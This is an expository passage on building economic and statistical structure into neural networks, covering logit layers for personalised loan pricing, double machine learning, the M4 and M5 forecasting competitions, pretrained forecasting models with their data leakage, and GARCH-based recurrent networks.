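Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best price requires extrapolation, which "by definition is based on assumptions and not the data". They cite the logit's sensible behaviour as an argument for economic structure, but a curve can give a plausible price and still be wrong.

The table uses an imaginary client whose chance of applying follows a logit with a = −2.4 and b = −0.05, close to the average values for the real clients, with the rate in percentage points. It compares this client's curve with three others that are practically identical to it at every tested rate. Revenue is the rate multiplied by the chance of applying, ignoring costs and defaults.

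| Demand curve | Chance of applying at 8% | At 11.75% | At 20% | Rate with the highest revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5.7% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 21% |
| Probit with the same level and slope at 8% | 5.7% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 19% |
| Logit whose price sensitivity doubles above 11.75% | 5.7% | 4.8% | 2.2% | 11.75% |
| Logit that becomes flat above 11.75% | 5.7% | 4.8% | 4.8% | None (infinite) |

Bertrand and colleagues used a probit for the original analysis. Switching from a logit to a probit changes the best rate by about two points, whereas a change in sensitivity just beyond the range of the data changes it by nine.

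Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Credit Elasticities in Less-Developed Economies*, found evidence of such a change when they analysed a slightly larger set of letters from the same lender, including some with rates above its standard ones. Demand fell gently as rates rose towards the standard level, but clients were much more sensitive to rates above it. In the working-paper version, Karlan and Zinman (2007) say that sensitivity jumped when the new rate was higher than the client's previous one, so clients may have been comparing offers with what they were used to paying. Higher rates also reduced repayment. They concluded that the standard rates were probably already the most profitable in the short run.

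The standard rate for high-risk clients was 11.75%, which is also the highest rate in the data that Farrell and colleagues used, so no method could have learned about the jump from those data. The logit in effect assumes there is no jump, since it extends the gentle slope below 11.75% to every higher rate. This assumption is much better than the forest's, but it still seems wrong for this lender. The obvious remedy would be to mail some offers at 13% or 15%. A flexible method might well then find the change that a logit would smooth over.

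### Two numbers for each client

The second and more ambitious part of the study lets clients differ. Farrell and colleagues keep the logit but let its intercept and price sensitivity depend on who the client is, much like the hybrid for the umbrella shop. Their network works in four steps:

1. The client's traits enter the hidden layers, but the interest rate does not.
2. A parameter layer turns the output of the hidden layers into two numbers for that client, an intercept a and a price sensitivity b.
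3. A model layer, which has no weights to train, calculates a + b·rate and converts it into a probability P, as in the umbrella shop's logit.
4. The loss compares P with whether the client applied, and training adjusts the earlier layers to reduce it.

An ordinary prediction network would instead take the rate as another input and have to learn from examples how the rate and the traits interact. The change takes only a few lines of code.

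A made-up version with two hidden units shows the arithmetic. Suppose the only traits are the number of earlier loans and the months since the last one. The first hidden unit, h₁, returns the number of earlier loans beyond three, or zero if there are fewer. The second, h₂, returns 12 minus the months since the last loan, or zero if that was over a year ago. The parameter layer then calculates

a = −3.2 + 0.1·h₁ + 0.1·h₂

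b = −0.08 + 0.015·h₁

A client with five earlier loans, the last six months ago, has h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 6. Her intercept is −3.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 = −2.4, and her price sensitivity is −0.08 + 0.03 = −0.05, the same as for the imaginary client in the table. At a rate of 8%, the model layer calculates −2.4 − 0.4 = −2.8 and converts it into a 5.7% chance of applying.

If she applies, the loss is −ln(0.057), or about 2.9, compared with 0.06 if she ignores the letter. In a logit, the derivative of the loss with respect to a is the prediction minus the outcome, here 0.057 − 1 = −0.943. The derivative with respect to b is that number multiplied by the interest rate, or about −7.5. The software passes these two derivatives back through the hidden layers to work out how to change each weight. The interest rate affects training only through the fixed formula.

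A second client has had two loans, the last one 15 months ago. Both hidden units return zero, so a = −3.2 and b = −0.08. At an interest rate of 8%, her chance of applying is 2.1%. The rate that brings in the most revenue from her is about 13%, compared with 21% for the first client. The network estimates such differences without a separate model for each group of clients.

In the real application, the network has two hidden layers of ten units each and uses eight facts about the client and 11 about the advertising. Farrell and colleagues let the intercept depend on all of them, but price sensitivity only on the facts about the client. This is another hard assumption. It rules out, for example, a photo making people less sensitive to the rate. The assumption may be reasonable, and someone could test it with the same data because the lender randomised both the rates and the advertising.

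### When the fixed layer is too rigid

The model layer is more restrictive when people choose between several options. Hetzenecker and Osterhaus (2022), in *Deep Learning for the Estimation of Heterogeneous Parameters in Discrete Choice Models*, applied the same kind of network to a 1998 survey in which Swiss travellers chose between car, train and the Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground line. A logit with three options assumes that when one becomes less attractive to a person, their probabilities of choosing the other two rise by the same percentage. The network therefore estimates that making car journeys 1% longer increases the use of both the train and the Swissmetro by 0.61%.

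Hetzenecker and Osterhaus also fitted a nested logit, an older econometric model that can treat some options as closer substitutes than others. Its estimates of the increase were 1.10% for the train and 0.40% for the Swissmetro. The network predicted held-out choices better than the nested logit, with an average log-likelihood of −0.753 compared with −0.772. But it could not have estimated different increases for the train and the Swissmetro, however many travellers the survey had included, because its fixed layer determines how people switch between options. The hidden layers can only change how price sensitivity depends on traits such as age or income, though they can do so in almost any way.

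In *Scalable Dynamic Pricing of Substitutable Products through Structure-Guided Policy Learning* (2026), a network chooses prices for a range of products, and a fixed logit layer converts those prices into purchase probabilities during training. The firm doesn't use the layer once the network is setting prices. The paper calls the layer "only a proxy" because real customers may not choose as a logit predicts. This use of the same equation requires fewer assumptions, since training can compare the layer's output with purchases from a richer model of customers. But the layer still influences which prices the network learns to set, even though someone inspecting the finished network wouldn't find a logit in it.

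### Why the structure saves data

As an earlier section explained, the theoretical error rate for an ordinary flexible method depends on its number of continuous inputs. Farrell and colleagues prove that for the structured network, only the client traits count toward that number. An ordinary network has to learn a separate response for every combination of client and interest rate, so it needs examples of similar clients who received similar interest rates. The structured network only has to learn a and b for each type of client, and it can learn them from clients of that type who received quite different interest rates.

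Two of the traits in the loan data are continuous. If the true functions have two well-behaved derivatives, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data with the structured network and 3.4 times as much with an ordinary one, ignoring logarithmic factors. This modest difference would grow in a model with ten prices, where an ordinary network would need 16 times as much data and the structured network still 2.8 times.

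The 2026 theorem also improves on the group's earlier work, which proved only a slower rate for standard fully connected networks. The new rate is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors.

In the theorem, yes-or-no traits don't affect the rate, because each one splits the clients into two groups with their own functions. This is correct but can mislead in practice, because the loan data have 17 traits that aren't continuous, and 17 yes-or-no traits can form 131,072 combinations, more than three times the number of clients. The number of combinations is a constant factor in the theorem, and it matters less as the data grow. With 40,507 clients, though, the network has to rely on its own soft assumptions about which combinations are similar.

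As with any parametric model, the saving also depends on the logit being correct, and a logit that fits well at the tested rates may still fit poorly at others.

### Personalised interest rates

Farrell and colleagues first used the network to estimate the average effect of the interest rate on loan applications. At the mean rate of 8.4%, increasing the rate by one percentage point lowers the chance of applying by 0.263 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.173 to 0.354. A simple model that ignores differences between clients gave 0.2505 on the same data, so the network was hardly needed for the average effect. The argument for using it depends on its estimates of individual clients' sensitivity to the rate, which varied considerably.

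To turn those estimates into prices, Farrell and colleagues wrote down the lender's expected profit from each client. The lender earns the interest if the client borrows and repays, loses the whole loan if the client defaults, and earns 1% a month on the money elsewhere if the client doesn't borrow. There were only 280 defaults, too few to estimate how default varies between clients, so they modeled default with a single logit that depends only on the interest rate.

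No formula gives the best rate, so a computer has to search for it client by client. The average best rate was 14.26% a month, with a 95% interval from 13.26% to 15.26%. Even the bottom of that interval is above 11.75%, the highest rate the lender had offered to anyone in the data. The interval shows how much the average would vary between samples if the logit held at all rates. It doesn't account for a jump in sensitivity like the one in Karlan and Zinman's study, and it assumes the default curve is known exactly, so the true uncertainty about the best rate is considerably wider than two percentage points.

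Expected profit from personalised rates was 4.95 cents per dollar offered, with an interval from 4.61 to 5.30 cents. This figure includes the return on money that clients didn't borrow. If the loans ran for the usual four months, that return would be about 3.8 cents, so most of the profit would not come from lending. To find out what personalisation is worth, the lender would also need to know the profit from the best single rate, and ideally it would test the personalised rates on new clients. Farrell and colleagues describe the exercise as an illustration that leaves out other factors relevant to the lender and its clients.

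### Margins of error after training

A margin of error for average profit should include the uncertainty in each client's fitted a and b, which came from a network trained on noisy data. Calculating each client's profit and applying the usual formula for the uncertainty of an average leaves this out, because it treats a and b as known. Also, if a regularisation penalty pulls the fitted curves in one direction, the errors for different clients don't cancel when the researcher averages them.

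Farrell and colleagues therefore use double machine learning, a method that Chernozhukov and colleagues set out in 2018. It corrects the average using the network's own prediction errors. Suppose the lender wants to know what share of all its clients would apply at a rate of 8%. The network's average prediction is 5%, but among a random group of clients who received that offer, 6% applied. The correction adds the missing percentage point. For more complicated quantities, the general form is

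corrected estimate = average of the network's answers + average of [weight × (outcome − predicted chance)]

The weight depends on how strongly the quantity responds to a and b, and on how much information the data contain about clients of that type. Statisticians call the expression inside the average an orthogonal score because small mistakes in the network's functions barely change its average. The remaining error is roughly the product of two mistakes, such as one in the demand functions and one in the weights, or the square of one of them. If both mistakes are about 5%, their product is about 0.25%.

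This also explains the earlier n^(−1/4) condition. When both mistakes shrink faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate at which ordinary sampling error shrinks. The network can therefore learn quite slowly and still allow a valid margin of error.

The correction works only if the prediction errors come from clients the network was not trained on. A network that had memorised its training data would have no errors on it, so the correction would be zero even if its predictions for everyone else were terrible. Researchers avoid this by splitting the sample. In the loan study, Farrell and colleagues divided the clients into 20 groups, trained on 19 of them, calculated the scores for the remaining one, and repeated this for every group. With a logit, the weights depend on a and b, so their method also splits each training set in two, using one part to fit the demand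 functions and the other to fit the weights.

Statisticians used to have to derive a new correction for each model and each quantity. Farrell and colleagues found a general formula that uses only ordinary derivatives of the loss and of the quantity of interest, which neural network software calculates automatically. This let them compute a confidence interval for the best interest rate, even though that rate has no explicit formula.

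In the loan data, the corrected estimate of profit fell outside the naive confidence interval, mainly because profit changes steeply with a and b, so small errors in them produce larger errors in estimated profit.

Farrell and colleagues suggest that a firm that has already decided to use the fitted rates can skip the correction, because it wants to know the profit from those rates, not from the ideal ones. But the firm still seems to need the correction, because the number of clients who accept those rates depends on real demand, which it knows only through the same noisy estimates. Choosing the best rate on a noisy curve also tends to make the firm overestimate its profit.

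These intervals apply to averages over clients. The theory doesn't provide intervals for an individual client's price sensitivity or best rate, although a lender would act on those numbers.

### How a penalty can spoil the interval

Hetzenecker and Osterhaus tested the method on data for which they knew the true sensitivities. They kept the real traits and journeys of the Swiss travellers but made up the travellers' sensitivities to cost, travel time and waiting time, making them depend on age, income and other traits. They then simulated the travellers' choices 1,000 times and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the true average sensitivities. This share, called coverage, should be 95%.

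Calculating the weights involves inverting a matrix, which can produce enormous values when the estimates are imprecise. A natural remedy is to put a squared penalty on the network that estimates this matrix. The table shows how coverage changed as the researchers strengthened the penalty. Each range spans the three sensitivities. The small sample has about 6,800 choices and the large one 50,000, and "repeated" means that the researchers split the data five times and took the median result.

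| Strength of the penalty | Small sample, one split | Small sample, repeated | Large sample, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 94–95% | 94–95% |
| 0.00001 | 92–94% | 92–95% | 92–94% |
| 0.0001 | 83–89% | 82–90% | 90–92% |
| 0.002 | 40–68% | 42–66% | 76–86% |

The strongest penalty made the results look more precise. In the small sample with one split, the average standard error for the cost sensitivity dropped from 6.85 to 0.75. But the penalty also biased the estimates, so the narrower intervals often missed the true value. A researcher with real data would see only the narrower intervals and might well take them as a sign of success.

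Without a penalty, coverage was 93% largely because the intervals were so wide, and about a quarter of the runs produced extreme standard errors. Repeated splitting cut the share of extreme runs to 5% without adding bias, and Hetzenecker and Osterhaus recommend it instead of a penalty. Even with repeated splitting, the average standard error for cost was 1.61, compared with 0.07 for a logit that had the correct equation for how preferences vary with traits. The flexible method detected that travellers cared about cost in 48% of the small samples and 89% of the large ones, while the correct logit detected it every time.

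That comparison shows how much worse the estimates are when the researcher doesn't know how preferences vary with traits. But assuming the wrong equation may be far worse. A logit that gave all travellers the same preferences had small standard errors, but its confidence intervals never contained the true value in any setting.

Hetzenecker and Osterhaus also used a conventional formula to calculate standard errors for a network without the correction. The resulting intervals were too wide: they covered the truth 99% to 100% of the time, and in the small sample they almost never showed that time or waiting mattered. In the loan study, the uncorrected interval was too narrow to include the corrected estimate. The two studies used different formulas for their uncorrected intervals, so a researcher can't assume that skipping the correction will give cautious results.

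The simulations covered only cases where the true sensitivities were linear functions of the traits and choices followed a logit, and they varied only one form of penalty. More complicated preferences might change the numbers, though there is no obvious reason why they would make penalties safer.

### If the lender had chosen the rates

None of these tools would have worked if the lender had set its rates in the usual way. Suppose half its clients are eager to borrow and half are reluctant, and its staff can tell which from a short conversation but don't record it. The staff offer eager clients 12% a month, because many will accept it, and reluctant clients 6%.

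| Clients | Would apply at 6% | Would apply at 12% | Rate offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| Reluctant | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| All clients | 15% | 7% | – |

In the lender's records, 10% of clients apply when the interest rate is 6%, and 12% apply when it is 12%. As in the umbrella shop, a network that predicts both shares perfectly gives an upward-sloping demand curve, even though demand in both groups actually falls sharply as the rate rises.

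The lender would earn less if it acted on this curve. It now earns an average of $1.02 in monthly interest for every $100 it offers, ignoring defaults. If it offered everyone 12%, only 7% of all clients would apply, and it would earn $0.84 rather than the $1.44 implied by the predictions. Even offering everyone 6% would earn more, at $0.90.

Putting a logit inside the network doesn't help, because it would fit the same two points with a positive price sensitivity. Double machine learning would then give a valid margin of error for the wrong quantity. The cause here is the staff's skill at judging clients rather than the weather, so more skilled staff produce more misleading records.

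Recording each client's eagerness would reveal the problem but not solve it. Every eager client received 12% and every reluctant one 6%, so the data contain no evidence of how either group would respond to another rate. In Farrell and colleagues' method, the matrix used to compute the weights then has no inverse, so the calculation fails. An ordinary network given eagerness and the interest rate as inputs would still make a prediction for eager clients at 6%, based entirely on its inductive bias.

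Economists who can't randomise prices often look for an instrument, something that changes the price but has no other effect on demand. Karlan and Zinman used one to study loan length. Some letters included an example loan of four, six or twelve months, chosen at random, and clients tended to pick the length they had seen. This let the researchers estimate the effect of loan length even though clients chose it themselves. Farrell and colleagues' framework can include instruments, but the user still has to assume that the instrument has no other effect.

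A milder version of the problem exists in the real loan data. The lender randomised rates only within each risk class, and low-risk clients received no offer above 7.75%. Low-risk clients also borrowed more often. Based on the shares that Bertrand and colleagues report, roughly 16% of them took out a loan, compared with about 5% of high-risk clients. A model that pooled all the clients and left out their risk class would mistake the difference between these groups for an effect of the rate, and would make demand look more sensitive to price than it is. Farrell and colleagues avoided this by using only the high-risk clients.

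## Forecasting competitions: statistical structure in the winning networks

The profit from personalised loan rates is only a calculation, because checking it would take another experiment with new clients. A forecast is easier to check, since anyone can wait and compare it with what happens. In forecasting competitions, the organisers publish the earlier part of many series, hold back the rest, and score every entrant's forecasts against it.

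The competition results are stronger evidence than researchers' tests of their own methods, because those researchers usually have the answers already and can try many settings. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports on a 2020 competition to forecast sales at the American retailer Walmart. Of the 5,507 teams, 7.5% beat the organisers' best benchmark with the forecasts they chose to enter. If every team could have picked its best submission after seeing the outcomes, as researchers testing their own methods usually can, 12.2% would have beaten it. Those researchers also choose the data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 46% of the methods could each be made to look best by choosing four suitable datasets.

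But a competition scores only predictions, so a model that didn't separate the effect of price from that of rain, as in the umbrella shop, could still do well. Many M5 teams used Walmart's prices as an input, but the scoring didn't test what would happen if Walmart priced differently. A competition also can't show how well a method would forecast after a new tax or a change in central bank policy, unless one occurs during the held-back period, which in M5 was 28 days in May and June 2016.

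### The hybrid that won M4

Spyros Makridakis has organised the M forecasting competitions since 1982, and simple methods have usually done as well as complicated ones. M4, in 2018, had 100,000 hourly to yearly series, mostly from business, finance and economics. Its benchmarks included Naïve2, which repeats the latest value after adjusting for the season, and a combined benchmark that averages three exponential smoothing methods. *The M4 Competition* (2018), the organisers' summary, reports that none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat the combined benchmark and only one beat Naïve2. The winner was a hybrid by Slawek Smyl of Uber, with an error nearly 10% below the combined benchmark's.

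Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, begins by saying that machine-learning algorithms are "not limited by assumptions", but the rest of the article explains which assumptions he had to add. The M4 series had no dates and came from many sources, so a network had trouble learning their seasonal patterns. Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018) write in *M4 Forecasting Competition* that networks trained across many series also tend to "average their responses too much".

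His solution was to give every series its own exponential smoothing equations, which track its level and seasonal pattern, and let a shared network forecast the rest. For quarterly sales the equations are

level = α × (sales / season) + (1 − α) × previous level

next year's season = β × (sales / level) + (1 − β) × this year's season

Suppose the umbrella shop's level was 200 umbrellas a quarter and its autumn factor is 1.2, so autumn sales are normally 20% above the level. Let α be 0.3 and β be 0.2. This autumn the shop sells 264 umbrellas.

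1. Dividing 264 by 1.2 gives seasonally adjusted sales of 220. The new level is 0.3 × 220 + 0.7 × 200 = 206.
2. Sales were 264 / 206 = 1.28 times the new level, so next year's autumn factor is 0.2 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.22.
3. To normalise the data, the program divides each recent quarter's sales by the latest level and by that quarter's seasonal factor, then takes the logarithm. This autumn becomes ln(264 / (206 × 1.2)) = 0.066.
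4. The network takes the recent normalised values and returns a number for each future quarter. If it returns 0.05 for winter, and the winter factor is 0.9, the forecast is exp(0.05) × 206 × 0.9 = 195 umbrellas. If it returned 0, the forecast would be 185.

If two shops' umbrella sales follow the same pattern but one sells ten times as many, their normalised values are the same, so the network can learn from both. The network is recurrent, meaning it works through a series in order and carries forward a summary of earlier values.

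Forecasters had long removed seasonality before training a network, but in a separate step that wasn't designed to improve the forecasts. Smyl fitted the seasonal adjustment and the network together. When a forecast is wrong, gradient descent adjusts both the network's weights and the series' own smoothing coefficients (α and β) and starting seasonal factors. A quarterly series has six of these series-specific numbers, while all the series in a training group share the network's weights.

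The equations impose the hard assumptions that the seasonal effect multiplies the level and that the season's length is fixed in advance, at four quarters or twelve months. Smyl dropped another assumption of the traditional Holt-Winters method, that trends are straight lines, because he saw no particular reason they should be. He also added a soft assumption that the level is smooth, by penalizing changes in its growth rate from one period to the next. Smyl thinks his entry might not have won without this penalty, since a smooth level made the network less likely to overfit spurious seasonal patterns.

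### The same accuracy without the equations

The organisers concluded that forecasters should pursue hybrids and combinations. Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, set out to challenge this with a network of ordinary layers grouped into blocks. Each block takes a stretch of recent history and produces a forecast and a reconstruction of that history. The next block works on what the reconstruction missed, and the final forecast is the sum of the blocks' forecasts.

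The network has two versions, both of which forecast by adding up simpler shapes. The generic version learns these shapes, while the other uses fixed ones, with simple polynomials for the trend and sine and cosine waves for the season. The table gives M4 scores, which average two measures of error relative to Naïve2. A score of 1 equals Naïve2's, and lower is better.

| Method | M4 score |
|---|---|
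| Best pure machine-learning entry | 0.915 |
| Best purely statistical entry | 0.861 |
| Second place, a machine-weighted mix of mostly statistical methods | 0.838 |
| Smyl's hybrid | 0.821 |
| N-BEATS with fixed trend and seasonal shapes | 0.798 |
| N-BEATS, generic | 0.797 |

The last two rows are the most informative because the two versions differ mainly in whether the shapes are fixed. Building in trends and seasons made practically no difference on M4 and very little on the older M3 data. On a set of tourism series, the generic version was slightly better.

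Oreshkin and colleagues designed their network after the M4 competition, when its answers were already public, although they properly tuned their settings on earlier data. Their scores also come from ensembles of 180 networks, while Smyl's final forecasts averaged fewer.

The generic version still depends on choices about time. Oreshkin and colleagues trained separate networks for yearly, monthly and other frequencies. The input for a monthly forecast always covers at least 36 months, so last year's value for the same month is in the same position each time and the network needs no seasonal formula to find it. For the yearly, quarterly and monthly series, they drew training examples only from the most recent part of each history, which assumes that patterns are not stable enough for older data to be a good guide to the future.

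### M5 and the trees

The M5 competition is better evidence against built-in structure, because no team had seen the sales it was forecasting. Teams forecast daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores, along with totals by store, state and product type. YeonJun Im, an undergraduate with little forecasting experience, won with an error 22.4% lower than that of the exponential smoothing benchmark. He used LightGBM, a program that builds a long sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. He trained 220 models and averaged six of them for each series. The runner-up used N-BEATS, a neural network, to adjust the forecasts of tree models. Third place went to an average of 43 neural networks, which improved on the benchmark by 20.2%.

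Im used the negative log-likelihood of a Tweedie distribution as his loss. This distribution allows many exact zeros and a long tail of large values, which suits products that sell on some days and not others. Choosing it is the kind of distributional assumption that an econometrician makes, although Makridakis and colleagues describe the top methods as "pure" machine learning that required little knowledge of forecasting. Im's inputs included the calendar, holidays, promotions and prices, so he didn't need an equation for the weekly pattern.

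The benchmark used only past sales, so part of the 22.4% probably reflects better information rather than weaker assumptions. When the organisers added data on promotions and events to another version of exponential smoothing, its error fell by about 6%.

The top 50 teams beat the benchmark by an average of 40% on Walmart's total sales but by only about 3% on individual products. Daily sales of one product are largely random, so a more flexible model can't help much, as with the Zurich lotteries.

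The scoring rule gave more weight to products that brought in more money, and the leading teams optimised for that weighting. When Makridakis and colleagues instead ranked the top 50 by their average position across all the series, Im came 13th and the runner-up 47th. A shop that cares equally about all its products might therefore prefer a different method, even with the same data.

### Forecasting without fitting

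Im still had to train his models on Walmart's sales. Since then, several companies have released networks that need no training on the user's data. Developers train such a network once on a huge collection of series, and it can then forecast a new series that a user enters. Examples include Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and TabPFN-TS, a forecasting version of the TabPFN network from the lottery tests. These networks still rely on assumptions, which come from the developers' choice of training series instead of an equation chosen by the user.

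Many of those series are artificial. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe how they trained Amazon's current model on a mixture of real series and synthetic ones from four sources:

- random combinations of a trend, a seasonal pattern and irregular movements
- autoregressions, in which each value depends on earlier values plus noise
- exponential smoothing models with random settings
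- Gaussian processes, which are random curves that can be straight, smooth or periodic, depending on randomly combined building blocks.

To create related series, they mix these together or let one series affect another after a delay. For example, they use vector autoregressions, a standard type of model in macroeconomics, with randomly drawn links between the variables. So exponential smoothing, which Smyl wrote into his model's equations, enters Chronos-2 through its training data. Researchers can also pretrain a network on prices simulated from an economic model, as a later section describes.

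A simplified example shows how the training mix affects forecasts. Suppose that every synthetic series has one month a year with 100 extra sales. In some series this is always the same month, and in the others it is a new random month each year. A developer trains a network on many such series to minimise squared error. A user then enters a real series whose extra sales have always come in December. The table shows how many extra sales an ideally trained network would forecast for next December.

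| Training series with a fixed peak month | After one December peak | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82 | 98 | 100 |
| 20% | 27 | 77 | 98 |

With one year of history, the forecast depends mostly on the mix of training series the developer chose, but after three years the mix hardly matters. It is therefore a soft assumption, like the penalties described earlier, though a user can't see it in the forecast or change it. The mix also acts as a hard assumption about any pattern missing from the training series. A network trained only on these two types would have no basis for forecasting a peak that moves one month later each year.

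Pretrained models now outperform traditional statistical methods on public benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks, using a skill score that measures the average reduction in error compared with repeating the last season's values. Chronos-2 scored 5.2 percentage points higher than TimesFM-2.5, the next best pretrained model, and 11.8 points higher than the best method fitted separately to each task. In pairwise comparisons, its win rate was 41.6 points higher than that of an ensemble of statistical methods. It also beat TabPFN-TS. These are the developers' own results, and one of them, Shchur, also led the work on fev-bench, but the margin over statistical methods is too large for a few lucky choices to explain.

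Part of the gain came from using other series. Chronos-2 can use related series and known future events when it forecasts a series. When the researchers turned this ability off, its skill score fell by 4.1 points.

### When the test data are in the training data

A more serious problem for these benchmarks is that the answers may be in the models' training data. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 pretrained models and found 401 datasets, of which only 6% had never appeared in any model's training. *fev-bench* (2025) relies on developers to report such overlaps and replaces a model's scores on the affected tasks with imputed ones. According to *TS-ICL* (2026), the reported overlap with *fev-bench* is 10% for TimesFM-2.5 and 28% for Moirai-2.0.

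Chronos-2's developers kept the test periods of GIFT-Eval, another major benchmark, out of the training data. Their first report, *Chronos-2* (2025), acknowledges that the training data did include earlier parts of some GIFT-Eval series. The developers also tested a version trained only on synthetic data, which can't have memorised any real series.

Information can also leak indirectly, through a different series from the same period. Meyer and colleagues trained small networks to forecast the S&P 500 during the Covid crash of early 2020, without including that index in the training data. Some networks had data on seven other stock indices up to the end of 2019. The rest had the same indices through 2020, data that a forecaster in January 2020 couldn't have had. Up to the start of May, the second group's average error was about 12% lower (190 index points against 217), although those seven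 indices were among 484 training series. After that, the two groups did equally well.

Direct leakage may matter less than many critics fear, at least for Chronos. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) compares American rain gauges whose records are in the original Chronos training data with nearby gauges whose records are not. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on. So did models whose published training lists don't include those gauges, which suggests that the gauges are harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, the researchers estimate that training on a gauge's record reduces the model's loss on that gauge by at most 5% or 6%.

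The study also planted copies of rainfall records in training data to test how many repetitions a model needs before it predicts those records unusually well. Most models needed between 8 and 80, whereas the original Chronos training covered each day of these records only about once. Memorization is a greater risk for TimesFM, because its published schedule implies several passes over its data and because its predictions also improved with near-copies and blends of a record. The study covers only one kind of data, and it can't measure indirect leakage because the comparison gauges recorded many of the same storms.

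The surest remedy is to collect forecasts before the outcomes occur. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a website that does this several times a day for electricity prices, demand and generation, with the same deadlines for pretrained models and statistical baselines. After a year, established pretrained models were still scoring well. But these series are long, with readings every 15 minutes or every hour, while economists often have only a few decades of quarterly figures.

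### Short series and large pools

Some of these results fit the idea that structure helps mainly when each series is short. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, the machine-learning methods that did poorly in M4 were fitted to each series separately, while the two best entries learned across series. Many of M4's yearly series had fewer than 30 observations, which is very little data for a flexible model. Its hourly series had at least 700. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) showed after the competition that simple machine-learning methods beat the statistical ones on the hourly series and came close to Smyl's accuracy.

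Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Before M4, Smyl had trained pure networks on the M3 data. They beat the classical methods on the yearly series, which are the shortest, but not on the monthly ones. The networks struggled with seasonality, even though he had removed it beforehand. Structure therefore seems to help most when a pattern is hard to learn from the available data. Either a longer history or many similar series can make the pattern easier to learn; N-BEATS, for example, had 48,000 monthly series from which to learn seasonal patterns.

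Pooling in itself need not exclude any forecast that separate fitting allows, so it need not replace the assumption of a particular equation with the assumption that all series are alike. Suppose that two shops each sold 100, 110 and 121 umbrellas in the last three years. A network trained on both will give them the same forecast, unless another input distinguishes them. Fitting the same exponential smoothing model to each shop separately would also give two identical forecasts.

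When each series has its own model, a statistician's equation largely determines whether growth of 10% a year is forecast to continue, whereas a pooled network learns this from what happened next in other series with similar histories. This works only if those series are a good guide to the one being forecast, which may not be true if, say, most of them come from young technology firms and the forecast is for a bakery.

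The competitors acted as if it mattered which series each model was trained on. Im trained separate models for each store, and for categories and departments within stores, although all his data came from one retailer. For some frequencies, Smyl trained several networks at once and assigned each series to the networks that forecast it best.

Pooling also adds less information when the series move together. The seven stock indices in the S&P 500 experiment all fell in the same few weeks, so they contain little more evidence about how markets crash than one index does. Most countries' growth rates also fall together in a global recession, so a network trained on 50 of them may have only a handful of separate recessions to learn from.

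## Volatility backtests: networks built around GARCH equations

When stock markets fall together, as they did in early 2020, prices usually keep swinging widely for weeks. Because large moves tend to follow large moves, the likely size of tomorrow's move is much easier to predict than its direction, which is very hard to predict. Economists measure these swings by the variance of returns or its square root, volatility. Banks use volatility forecasts to estimate how much they could lose, and traders use them to price options.

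The best-known equation for the purpose is GARCH(1,1), which Tim Bollerslev published in 1986:

variance today = w + a·(yesterday's return)² + b·(yesterday's variance)

Suppose w = 0.05, a = 0.08 and b = 0.90, with returns in percent. Yesterday the market fell 3%, and the day's variance was 1.5. Today's variance is 0.05 + 0.08 × 9 + 0.90 × 1.5 = 2.12, so volatility rises from 1.22% to 1.46%.

A GARCH(1,1) model can describe decades of returns with three coefficients only under strong assumptions. The coefficients are fixed, so a 3% fall has the same effect in 1995 as in 2020. A 3% gain gives the same variance forecast as a 3% fall, 2.12, although volatility usually rises more after losses. The variance also always drifts back to the same long-run level, here 0.05 / (1 − 0.08 − 0.90) = 2.5, closing half the expected gap in about 34 trading days.

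Econometricians have relaxed each of these. The GJR version, for example, gives losses an extra coefficient. If a were 0.03 and the extra coefficient were 0.10, today's variance would be 2.57 after the 3% fall and 1.67 after a 3% gain. But someone first had to notice the asymmetry and write it into the equation.

### The equation as a small recurrent network

A recurrent network keeps a running summary of earlier values, called the hidden state. The simplest kind updates it by adding a constant, a weight times the new input and a weight times the old state, then taking the tanh of the sum. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From GARCH to Neural Network for Volatility Forecast*, point out that GARCH(1,1) has the same form, but without the tanh or a separate output layer. Its input is the squared return, and its state is a single number, the variance. The constant is w, the weight on the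 input is a, and the weight on the old state is b.

To be fully equivalent to a GARCH model, the network must also minimise the same loss, the negative log-likelihood of the returns. Zhao and colleagues built such networks, and their forecasts were similar, but not identical, to those of standard GARCH software. On the S&P 500, the mean squared error was 0.076 for the software and 0.086 for the network. Both used the same equation and data, so the difference came from the training procedure, including a different optimiser.

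They then relaxed the equation by adding an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory cell and gates that control what it keeps. Their GARCH-LSTM forecasts

variance today = (GARCH output) × (1 + k·tanh(memory))

where training chooses k. With k = 0 this is GARCH again, so its assumptions are weaker than GARCH's in the sense used earlier. With k = 0.3, the network could move the forecast of 2.12 to anything between 1.48 and 2.76. The result also feeds into the next day's calculation. The response to a given return can therefore depend on what happened over the preceding weeks, which no choice of w, a and b allows.

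Zhao and colleagues tested this on about 2,500 daily returns for each of five series: three US stock indices, the euro-dollar rate and gold. They kept roughly the last tenth of each series for testing. For one-day-ahead forecasts, the hybrid's mean squared error was lower than GARCH(1,1)'s by 19% for gold, 16% for the NASDAQ and 8% for the S&P 500, and there was little or no difference for the other two series. The hybrid's error was also 5% to 43% lower than that of a plain LSTM trained on a similar likelihood.

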